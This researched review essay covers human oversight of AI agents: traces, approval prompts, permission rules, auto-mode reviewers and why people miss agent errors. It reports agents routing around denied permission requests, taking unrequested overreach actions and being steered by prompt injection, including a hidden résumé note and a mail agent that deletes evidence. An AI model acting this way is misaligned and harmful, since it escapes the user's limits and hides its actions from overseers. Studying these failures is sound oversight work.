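An agent can make the right tool call, read the whole result and report it faithfully, and still be wrong because the tool returned a false result. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models plausible but false results from a web search, a subagent and a program that runs code. On average, the agents adopted the false result more than a third of the time with each tool, and 68.0% of the time with web search. They had often answered the same question correctly without the tool.

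Some agents questioned the false result in their reasoning and even stated the correct answer there. In these cases, a host that displays reasoning text could alert the user, although the first five checks would all pass.

The sixth check needs a source that doesn't depend on the tool. For actions, this often means looking at what changed. *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web agent that was supposed to add adults to a hotel booking but clicked the "+" next to "children". A log entry reading "clicked +" looks right, but the booking page shows the wrong number of adults. The paper's system checks the page's state before and after key steps, so the user can verify a few page states instead of replaying every click.

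In the travel task, the user could open the expense system, filter it to March and find five rows instead of three. Asking the agent to search again would be a weaker test, since it might skip page 2 a second time. The expense system won't include a taxi fare that nobody entered, so the user would need a bank statement to find one. To confirm that the email went out, they could check the sent folder. If it matters that Dana received it, they could ask her.

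## Whether people find errors when they can see the steps

The six checks work only if someone carries them out and knows what to look for. Many hosts offer a trace, a step-by-step display of an agent's actions, which should make this easier. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that works in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents.

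### Wrong results beside a full trace

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Their screens showed the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries, screenshots and a live view of the browser. Participants could change the plan or take over the browser. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, about half of the results were still wrong.

| Task | Wrong results | What typically went wrong |
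|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | An item was missing from the cart |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the appetizer section |
| Compare annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a child's price that it couldn't find |

The faulty pizza order came from a participant who had added garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two. Because the log was wrong, the participant needed the last of the six checks, which the browser view could have provided.

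In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent estimated the child's price. Three of the participants in those attempts noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two people became aware of this, one because the agent asked and one because they happened to be watching at that moment.

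These counts combine the agent's mistakes with people's failure to notice them or, as with the three participants above, to repair what they had noticed, so they are not detection rates. Because every participant had a trace, the study can't show whether having one helped. What counted as an error also sometimes depended on the participant's standards. One participant saw that the agent had found five of the six tuna recipes and decided this was "probably good enough".

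Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, and several checked it only when something in the final answer seemed unlikely. Users who do this would notice an absurd total but miss a wrong one that is believable, such as the $825 in the travel task.

### Three ways to summarize a trace

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays and placed each beside the full trace. Participants imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. Eight of them had also been in the first study. The travel task examples in this table are invented.

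| Display | What it might show for the travel task | Wrong answers caught | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | Search expenses → add the amounts → send the email | 39% | 427 s |
| Citations | "The user spent $825", linked to the three expense rows | 52% | 294 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | "Only expenses from March", ticked; "Assumes that the first page is complete" | 65% | 542 s |

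There is only weak evidence that the list of requirements and assumptions works best, even though it had the best result. The percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements, so each display differs from the next by only three judgements. Each display also had its own tasks, two with a wrong answer and one with a right answer, and the flowchart's may have been harder.

People also spent the longest with the list. They turned to the original trace eight times while using the list, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Some said the list felt cut off from what the agent had done, and they went to the trace to recover the context. The extra reading may explain part of the better result.

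Participants nevertheless gave a plausible reason why the list could help. An assumption identifies a choice the agent might have made differently, which a list of completed steps doesn't do. One person valued the display because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the flowchart and citations made the result seem more certain than it was. In the travel task, "Assumes that the first page is complete" would direct users to the missing rows, provided whoever wrote the list had recognized the assumption.

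### A redesigned trace

The researchers then built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption in the list to highlighted passages in the full trace and its screenshots. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the original trace and four with the redesigned one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

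| | Original trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when people missed a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when people accepted a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People caught the same number of wrong answers with either interface. The paper doesn't report that number, but it follows from the published averages for each group of judgements. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the redesigned trace because people rejected two right answers with the original trace and none with the redesigned one.

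The two rows on confidence are more troubling when read together. With the original trace, people who wrongly accepted an answer were about 1.4 points less confident than people who rightly accepted one. That doubt could have prompted users to look again. With the redesigned trace, people were slightly more confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones.

How much weight can such small numbers bear? The researchers report effect sizes, which express a difference relative to how much individual ratings vary. For confidence in missed errors, the difference is 1.18 points and the typical spread of the ratings is about 1.34:

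```text
effect size = (4.82 − 3.64) / 1.34 ≈ 0.88
```

A correction for small samples reduces this to 0.85. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Each estimate has a 95% confidence interval, a range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data.

| Outcome | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time to catch a wrong answer | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
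| Overall accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence in missed errors | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The time saved could be anywhere from none to very large. For accuracy, the interval runs from a medium loss to a large gain, so "no meaningful improvement" describes the results for these 12 people but doesn't prove that the design is useless. The study had 24 judgements of wrong answers per interface, and it would have needed about 160 to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% caught to 69%.

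The interval for confidence only just excludes zero. It also treats 22 missed errors by at most 12 people as independent, so a stricter calculation might include zero. It is therefore plausible that a well-organized trace gives people false confidence, but this needs a larger study. The researchers also note that many participants simply redid the task in the browser, which could have reduced the difference in results between the two interfaces. Several said they would not do this in everyday life.

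### Silent defects in finished code

A larger experiment looked at errors that are not flagged on screen. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to build six small features with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had a blatant defect, which failed an automatic check and triggered a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the check.

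Participants could read and edit all of the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They were told in the instructions that the automatic check covered only basic functionality. They wore eye-tracking glasses, and after each task they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
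|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Keeps the first status report instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waiting list | Keeps the first request listed instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
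| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The share of defects fixed varied ninefold between tasks, but average confidence stayed close to 4 and barely differed between people who had fixed the defect and people who had missed it. In 34 of the 43 misses, people reported a confidence of 4 or 5. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on the choice of defects, while the finding that confidence is a poor predictor of success is more robust.

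The study has no matching detection rate for the blatant defects, because participants had to deal with them to get the check to pass before they could hand over their work. The comparison therefore can't show how much better people are at catching an error that the software reports.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each silent defect:

| Stage reached | Attempts, of 71 |
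|---|---|
| Some checking beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| A check aimed at a risk in this particular task | 40 |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognized the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. Almost everyone did some checking, but more attempts failed at the next step than at any other, when people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" the code. In the billing task, neither would necessarily have revealed the defect. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should come to zero, but to think of that test, someone has to suspect that refunds might be handled wrongly. Only five attempts failed because the participant misread the evidence.

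A host can't easily tell from a person's behaviour whether they are checking properly. Across all participants, those who fixed a silent defect moved their gaze between fewer points per minute, but the pattern reversed among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other. Time on the task was a stronger sign. People spent 10.8 minutes on the defects they recognized and 5.8 on those they missed, although time spent repairing the code must account for some of that difference.

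After participants learned how their code had performed on the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often, but more of their checks exposed the defect and they were better at recognizing it. Their average confidence hardly changed. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. That is a good reason to look harder in an experiment, but people rarely have it at work.

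Seeing an obvious failure may also make people more attentive for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is based on only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

### Two studies with better results

Better displays of an agent's steps have produced large gains in other experiments. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) built VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's work as a branching diagram. Each step has an icon for its type, larger symbols mark slower steps, and failed steps appear in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions, each about a different trace from a real coding session. They each saw half of the traces in VibeTrace and half in the plain text log of OpenCode, the underlying coding agent.

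They answered 95% of the questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the text log. Their average time was 44.0 seconds with VibeTrace and 99.7 seconds with the text log. With 100 answers in each format, the difference is too large to be due to chance.

The questions were about how the agent had proceeded, where an error had occurred or what had caused it. Anyone asked the second or third kind of question learns from it that something went wrong. Yan and colleagues give an example of how the red marks help. A user saw three red steps in a long research task, opened the first and found that a search service had refused a request. This failure did no harm because later searches worked. From a summary at the end, the user learned that the other two steps had failed because the agent had no permission to write files.

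All three failures had already produced error messages. In the travel task, however, the expenses server returned three valid rows and reported no error. VibeTrace would have shown both the search and the email as ordinary successful steps.

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested PISTA, an Excel add-in that involves users while the agent is still working. It pauses at each meaningful change, explains it and shows the formula and the cells involved. The user can ask about the step, correct it or try an alternative. Sixteen participants completed one financial task with PISTA and another with a version of the same agent that lacked these features, made all its changes at once and then summarized them.

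| Average per session | Agent without the features | PISTA |
|---|---|---|
| Points in people's explanations of what the agent did | 2.94 | 4.38 |
| Issues detected | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Share of subtasks completed correctly | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Participants clearly understood more, describing more of the agent's procedure and more of the logic behind the formulas. The effect on the spreadsheets was slight, a difference of 0.03, or roughly two subtasks out of 80. People and PISTA together detected about one extra issue in every three sessions, counting issues that PISTA itself pointed out. The researchers report no statistical test for that difference.

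Sabouri and colleagues conclude that good oversight requires taking part in an agent's decisions instead of reviewing them afterwards. Their experiment can't separate the effect of taking part from that of reviewing, because PISTA offered explanations, formulas and suggestions as well as pauses, and the comparison agent had none of these. Participants did say the steps exposed problems they would have missed. One noticed a formatting decision they would not otherwise have thought to verify.

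They also trusted PISTA more, which the researchers see as trust based on checking. The results also support the more worrying reading that people trusted it too much. One participant said that, because they trusted it, they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough", and trust rose much more than the share of correct work did.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarize a study of agents that operate a computer, in which there is a similar pattern. The way people supervised the agent affected how many problematic actions they were exposed to more than it affected their ability to correct them.

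### Understanding a trace and noticing an error

The simplest explanation for these mixed results is that the experiments set different tasks. A better layout helps people find a failure in the trace faster when they already know the run failed. If they have a plausible answer instead, the layout can't help until they suspect an error and start looking.

The gap between VibeTrace's 95% and the 39% for silent defects only weakly supports this idea, because the two studies differ in almost every other way too. Comparisons within a single experiment, where the people and the agent stayed the same, are stronger support. PISTA's users understood more but completed about as much correctly as before. With the redesigned Magentic-UI trace, people found errors sooner but didn't find more of them.

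*ReTrace* (2025) is a third case, though it tested diagrams of a model's reasoning rather than displays of its tool calls. The diagrams helped people understand how the reasoning was structured, but participants judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the raw text, and 16 and 17 of 18 with the two kinds of diagram. The questions were easy and left almost no room for improvement, so this is mild evidence at best.

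There are other possible explanations. VibeTrace's baseline was a plain terminal log, whereas the original Magentic-UI trace already had summaries and linked screenshots, which made it harder to improve on. The studies of error detection were also small enough to miss a useful improvement. The two abilities must be connected to some extent, since nobody can recognize a wrong formula without understanding what it does.

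The approval experiment with four prompts suggests a middle position, that a trace may help when it directs users to the comparison that matters. People approved fewer unsafe calls when the screen put the user's restriction beside the history of the task, which showed them what to compare. The list of assumptions in the second Magentic-UI study works in a similar way. Showing the agent's steps clearly may not be enough to direct users to that comparison.

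An experiment could settle much of this by showing everyone the same traces in the same two layouts. Half of the participants would learn that the run had failed and look for the cause. The others would receive the answer and use it. If the better layout helped only the first group, the task would be the explanation. None of the experiments above varied the task this way. The Magentic-UI participants were asked "Is this result correct?" about every answer, so their detection rates are probably higher than those of people with other things to do.

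### Why a reasonable process makes a wrong answer believable

When participants in the second Magentic-UI study accepted a wrong answer, the reason they gave most often was the way the agent had worked. "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," one wrote. Another said that the steps in the plan seemed logical, "so I would believe it is correct".

When checking an answer would take as long as doing the task, users can reasonably judge it by asking whether they would have gone about the task in the same way. This method catches errors in the plan. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether the person who wrote a review had a child, which the task required.

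Many errors happen in carrying out a sound plan. "Search for the March expenses, add them up, send the total" is exactly what a careful person would do, and it remains so when the agent reads one page of two. A reasonable process is then about as common among wrong answers as among right ones, and seeing it should change the user's mind very little. Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and that the process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

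```text
right answers with a reasonable process:  70 × 0.95 = 66.5
wrong answers with a reasonable process:  30 × 0.80 = 24
share that are right:  66.5 / (66.5 + 24) ≈ 73%
```

The chance that the answer is right has risen only from 70% to 73%. If the user instead compared the number of rows with the expense system, and all of the right answers but only three of the wrong ones passed, a match would raise the chance to 96%. The flowchart is pleasant to read but does almost nothing to help users detect this kind of error. It also had the lowest detection rate of the three displays, which is consistent with this argument, although the tasks were unequal, so the comparison is uncertain.

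Understanding how a result was produced also feels like verifying it. A participant in *ReTrace* said that confidence "comes from understanding how it got this result". But a person can follow every step of a calculation without learning whether its inputs were complete. In the third Magentic-UI study, people often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or the match between a screenshot and the text, and missed an error elsewhere. In the travel task, they would confirm the sum, and each successful check would make the total seem more reliable.

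The display can make an agent's false claims more convincing. The researchers filled in the redesigned Magentic-UI interface by hand and deliberately followed the agent's trace, so a requirement got a green tick even if the trace falsely stated that the agent had met it. The tick looks like an independent check, although it only repeats the agent's claim. The researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

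People may sense that an agent has left something out but be unable to check, because an omission leaves no entry in the record. Every participant in the third study felt on at least one task that the agent had not been thorough enough. One said they were trusting it to have searched completely and could only check "certain facts if they're right or wrong".

Research on explanations from language models supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of wrong answers among those people judge correct. It was 41.9% when people saw the model's reasoning, 43.6% when they saw a summary of it, and lowest when they saw points for and against the answer. By the same measure, false trust in the third Magentic-UI study was about a third with both traces. People accepted 33 answers with the original trace and 35 with the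 redesigned one, and 11 were wrong in each case.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared a model's explanation of an answer with passages retrieved from the source document. Both made checking more efficient. The explanation led people to rely on the answer more and miss more errors, while the passages led them to rely on it less than the document alone did. The paper attributes this difference to the fact that passages only automate gathering information, whereas an explanation also recommends a verdict. A trace can include raw tool results, which leave the judgment to the user, or statements such as "I have all the March expenses", which already contain a judgment.

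*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that agreement with a model's answer was the strongest influence on trust, even when the reasoning behind it was flawed, and that people who agreed more detected fewer of the flaws. Users would therefore check a total less critically if it was close to what they expected than if it surprised them.

The problem is older than language models. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people used a simple statistical model's predictions about apartments. Those who could see how the model worked were less likely to correct it when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected information overload, and a later look at their data showed that the group with the most information to read did worst. Seeing every number the model used seems to have left those participants less attention for the unusual apartment.

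## How users treat approval prompts and logs in daily use

Most of the experiments so far gave people a task and asked them to judge the result. At work, a developer using an agent under deadline must decide many times a day, without being asked to check anything, whether to read an approval prompt or open the trace.

### What practitioners say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Eight of the 115 had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so the other 107 answered the questions about permission requests.

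| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| They check the agent's reasoning trace, logs or steps | 67.0% of 115 |
| They have doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed | 62.6% of 115 |
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% of 107 |
| They skim them | 33.6% of 107 |
| They approve by default | 20.6% of 107 |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% of 107 |

The shares overlap because people could choose several answers, and many behave differently from one task to the next. More than three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Looking more closely at unexpected requests is less protective than it sounds, because a person has to read a request to find out that it is unexpected.

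These answers probably overstate how carefully people review prompts. People are more likely to remember a prompt that made them stop and think than one they approved by reflex. Careful review is also part of being a good professional, so few people like to admit that they skip it, even anonymously. The researchers recruited volunteers through their own contacts, Reddit and other social media, so people with strong views on permissions may be overrepresented. The researchers think the true share of people who grew less careful is probably higher than the 33.6% who admitted it.

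The answers are also not fully consistent. Elsewhere in the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permission requests, so at least 24 of the 107 must have said this without also saying they read the requests carefully. Perhaps they look only at the part they consider important. About a third said they check which file a request names, and a quarter said they look at the command or title.

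A similar gap appeared in how well users said they understood their agents. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agent does. Almost half of the interviewees, who answered in their own words, described their understanding as partial or absent. The two groups answered in different formats, so the results are only loosely comparable.

The interviews illustrate how users become less attentive. One practitioner worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests again and again. Another said that under a three-hour deadline they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. A third complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

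Denying requests also caused problems. One interviewee denied several requests while debugging with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was staying within the limits they had tried to set. Agents normally look for another way when a call fails, and this is often useful. But a user who clicks "deny" may mean "don't do this at all", while the agent is told only that one call failed.

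### What checking the log amounts to

Two thirds of respondents said they check traces or logs, which could mean anything from a glance to a line-by-line review. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found that they mostly glanced at logs. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never opened its reasoning unprompted. One described "eyeballing" the log to see that the agent had done what it said.

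They looked more closely when something seemed odd, such as a run that took far too long. The Magentic-UI participants used their traces in much the same way. In both cases, users can miss errors that don't make a run seem odd. For example, an agent that skips one of two pages of expenses without saying so won't take longer, and may finish early.

The developers did most of their checking after the agent had finished, when they reviewed its code. Several treated the agent's plan as an accurate description of its work, although agents in the recorded coding sessions abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps on average. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

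The developers checked more when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that knowledge in meetings. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. The researchers suspect that live monitoring was rare partly because developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. That explanation may be out of date, since agents now work for much longer at a stretch. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, so their habits may reflect one company's culture.

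In the larger survey, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Even so, 57.9% wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity. Such a record is still valuable when something goes wrong, even if nobody routinely reads it.

### Why a high approval rate proves little by itself

Records of users' clicks don't depend on users' memories, which can be flattering. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that, by default, asked for approval before running a command or changing a file, and reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. The company doesn't explain the difference. Users may have become less attentive, the agent may have made fewer bad proposals, or Anthropic may have counted differently.

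Both numbers sound damning, and Anthropic reads the second as a sign that many users click by reflex. But most of what a coding agent proposes is probably harmless, so someone who read every prompt would also approve nearly all of them. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed commands are dangerous. A careful user refuses nine of those and also turns down 2% of the harmless ones as unnecessary. A careless user reads nothing and happens to refuse 3% of everything. These figures are invented:

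```text
careful user:   990 × 0.98 + 10 × 0.10 ≈ 971 approvals (97.1%)
careless user:  1,000 × 0.97           = 970 approvals (97.0%)
```

The careful and careless users have almost identical approval rates, yet the careful user stops nine dangerous commands and the careless one stops 0.3 on average. An approval rate mainly reflects how often the agent proposes something acceptable. Judging how closely people pay attention requires data on how they handle the few requests they should refuse.

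Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users are evidently willing to say no, but the gap doesn't necessarily mean they pay less attention to individual requests. A plan contains many choices a user might want to change, and rejecting it may be the easiest way to ask for a revision. An individual request may cover one small step of a plan the user has already accepted, so even attentive users would refuse it less often.

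### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic also tested how people respond to requests they ought to refuse. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

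Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a language model reviews calls in place of the user, and the model blocked 937 (89%). The model blocked 800 commands that the person approved and allowed only six that the person refused. By subtraction, the model and the person both allowed the remaining 110.

The company had an interest in these results, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was. The testers weren't risking their own code or data, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work, though knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. The 13.6% figure may therefore not apply to ordinary users. But users would have to refuse such commands almost four times as often in real work to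 stop even half of them.

Testers also refused less often as prompts accumulated. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. Habituation, in which people pay less attention to a prompt after seeing it repeatedly, would produce this pattern. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked through quickly from the start.

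Salerno and colleagues trace the idea of habituation to research on security warnings, which found that people pay less attention to a warning after repeated exposure. Studies of browser warnings found that a warning's appearance affects how people respond, and studies of Android permission screens found that users paid them limited attention and understood them poorly. Agents add a difficulty because a coding agent can ask to run a command the user has never seen before, in a dialog that looks like all the others, while an Android permission covered a fixed resource such as the camera.

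Repeated approval can have other causes. An agent that has behaved well for a month may deserve less scrutiny, and someone in a rush may approve a request they would normally question. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating a user's past clicks as preferences, because software that learned from them could permanently adopt choices the user made out of fatigue.

### Turning the prompts off

Many users stop approving individual calls. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allow every command, and others allow any Python or JavaScript program, which is nearly as permissive because such a program can also delete files or send data. About 62% of users had at some point switched off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and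 a quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts off.

An Anthropic study from February 2026 compared new and experienced users. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users did so in over 40% of sessions, according to Blockchain News, but they also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

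Growing trust may not explain all of the increase. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's text, notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the change may come from people discovering the settings and choosing what they had wanted all along.

The increase in interruptions is just as ambiguous. Anthropic's researchers see interrupting as a more efficient way of supervising, and argue against rules that would require approval for every action. Some increase would follow from switching to automatic approval alone, because users who approve each call can stop the agent by refusing one, while users with automatic approval can stop it only by interrupting. Experienced users may well have also learned when to step in, but the counts don't measure whether they interrupted at the right moments.

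Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. A user in this mode may see no approval prompts until the reviewing model has blocked three calls in a row or 20 in a session.

The programmer Willison agreed that constant requests for approval don't make people behave safely, but noted that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of real mistakes by agents, though this was measured on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic's engineers wrote at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The August results don't contradict this, because they compare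 the model with typical reviewers, few of whom were careful.

### Rules that users write in advance

A standing rule, such as "never delete anything", settles a whole class of actions before the agent starts. This seems a sensible answer to habituation, because the user can think about the question once, calmly, instead of 50 times in a hurry. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who don't work in software.

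All participants supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the agent might offer to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, or read the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. People in the third group first wrote four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

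| | Approve every action (34 people) | Model decides when to ask (44) | Standing rules (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach that the user approved | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 245 (54%) |
| Overreach that ran automatically | 0 | 0 | 15 (6%) |
| Overreach blocked | 142 (60%) | 166 (54%) | 97 (40%) |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment for differences between actions and their order, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-assisted design, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

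People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most rules left the decision to a later prompt instead of settling it in advance. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, but also 11 necessary ones.

Choosing "ask" was defensible for spending money, because that category covered both the airport ride the user had requested and the lounge pass nobody had requested. Neither "allow" nor "never" would have been right every time. This can't explain the answers about private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing the user wanted, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't know in advance what the agent would try to do, and keeping the decision open probably felt like the cautious option.

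Fatigue from too many prompts is unlikely to explain why people approved so much overreach when asked. The group with standing rules saw far fewer prompts than the group asked to approve every action, but approved 67% of the overreach it was asked about, compared with 40%. Part of that gap arises because "never" rules automatically blocked requests that people would probably have refused, which removed those refusals from the count. But even when those automatic blocks are included, as in the table, more overreach went ahead with rules than without. Perhaps people who had written rules felt that the main precautions were already in place, but Yan's experiment can't test that.

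Better filtering may not fix approval prompts. In the second group, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the user and only three harmless ones, which is close to ideal, but people still approved 46% of the overreach.

Some of these approvals were hardly mistakes. Calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as overreach because nobody had requested it, and 88% of the people asked to approve every action allowed it. Approval rates for the other six actions were 32% in the first group, 40% in the second and 61% for the prompts that standing rules produced, so leaving out the call doesn't change how the groups rank. Before the simulated day, everyone had answered questions about some of the same actions. The group with standing rules later approved 24 of 56 overreach actions for which they had answered "never".

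All three groups reported a strong sense of control. The rules didn't reliably save time. People needed 129 seconds on average, including the time spent writing the rules, compared with 142 seconds for approving everything. The saving could grow over months of use, since people write the rules only once. But nobody in the experiment risked their own money or messages. Narrower rules, such as "ask only about new recipients", might also have worked better than four broad ones.

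### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

A user can also supervise an agent by watching it work and stepping in. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using websites with dark patterns. These are designs that push visitors towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's web agent Operator doing eight others, with its plan shown beside the video. They could pause the video, let it continue to show approval, or skip the task to object.

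People avoided several of the tricks more often when watching the agent than when working alone. The share who avoided a harmful default setting rose from 33% to 80%, and the share who avoided misleadingly worded questions rose from 45% to 82%. The paper states that people did better under supervision in 14 of 16 tasks, but its table shows improvement in ten, a tie in four and worse results in two. In one of those two, forced registration, avoidance fell from 40% to 25%. The individual figures are rough because each task had only about 11 people per condition, so one person changes a result by roughly nine points.

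The improvement didn't come from noticing more dark patterns. People reported noticing none in 66% of the tasks where they supervised the agent and 59% of those they did alone. They often stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and so avoided a dark pattern they hadn't noticed. Stopping is easy when the task is someone else's, and a person who needed the purchase might have let the agent continue.

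Tang and colleagues observed that people supervising an agent narrowed their attention to what the agent was doing. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one said of the others on the page, "I did not even see other ones." Eight people described switching between the agent's plan and its actions, and often missing something in between. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. But when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, participants almost always examined the action before they agreed, though a prompt that appears once or twice in a short task hasn't had time to become routine.

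### Noticing a compromised agent

People in these tests at least knew that their job was to supervise. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants ordinary jobs to do with an agent's help and didn't present the study as a security test. Attacks in the nine scenarios corrupted what the agent read, what it remembered or what its tools did, so that it worked against the user. In one scenario, participants played a personnel manager choosing the best candidate from a set of résumés, where a hidden note in a résumé could tilt the agent's recommendation.

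Only 8.6% of participants, about 26 people, noticed that something was wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Yet 75.3% had felt confident that they could perceive the risks of AI. Technical experts were often easier to deceive, which Li and colleagues attribute to the experts trusting the agent's process over the content it produced. The Magentic-UI participants made the same mistake when they were persuaded by a reasonable-looking trace.

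Carelessness alone doesn't explain the 8.6%. In the résumé task, the instruction was hidden, but a suspicious participant could still open the documents and compare the candidates. An attack on a mail agent may leave even less to find, because the agent can send data to the attacker and then delete the evidence from the mailbox. Even a careful user could miss that unless the host application recorded the agent's calls where the agent couldn't erase them.

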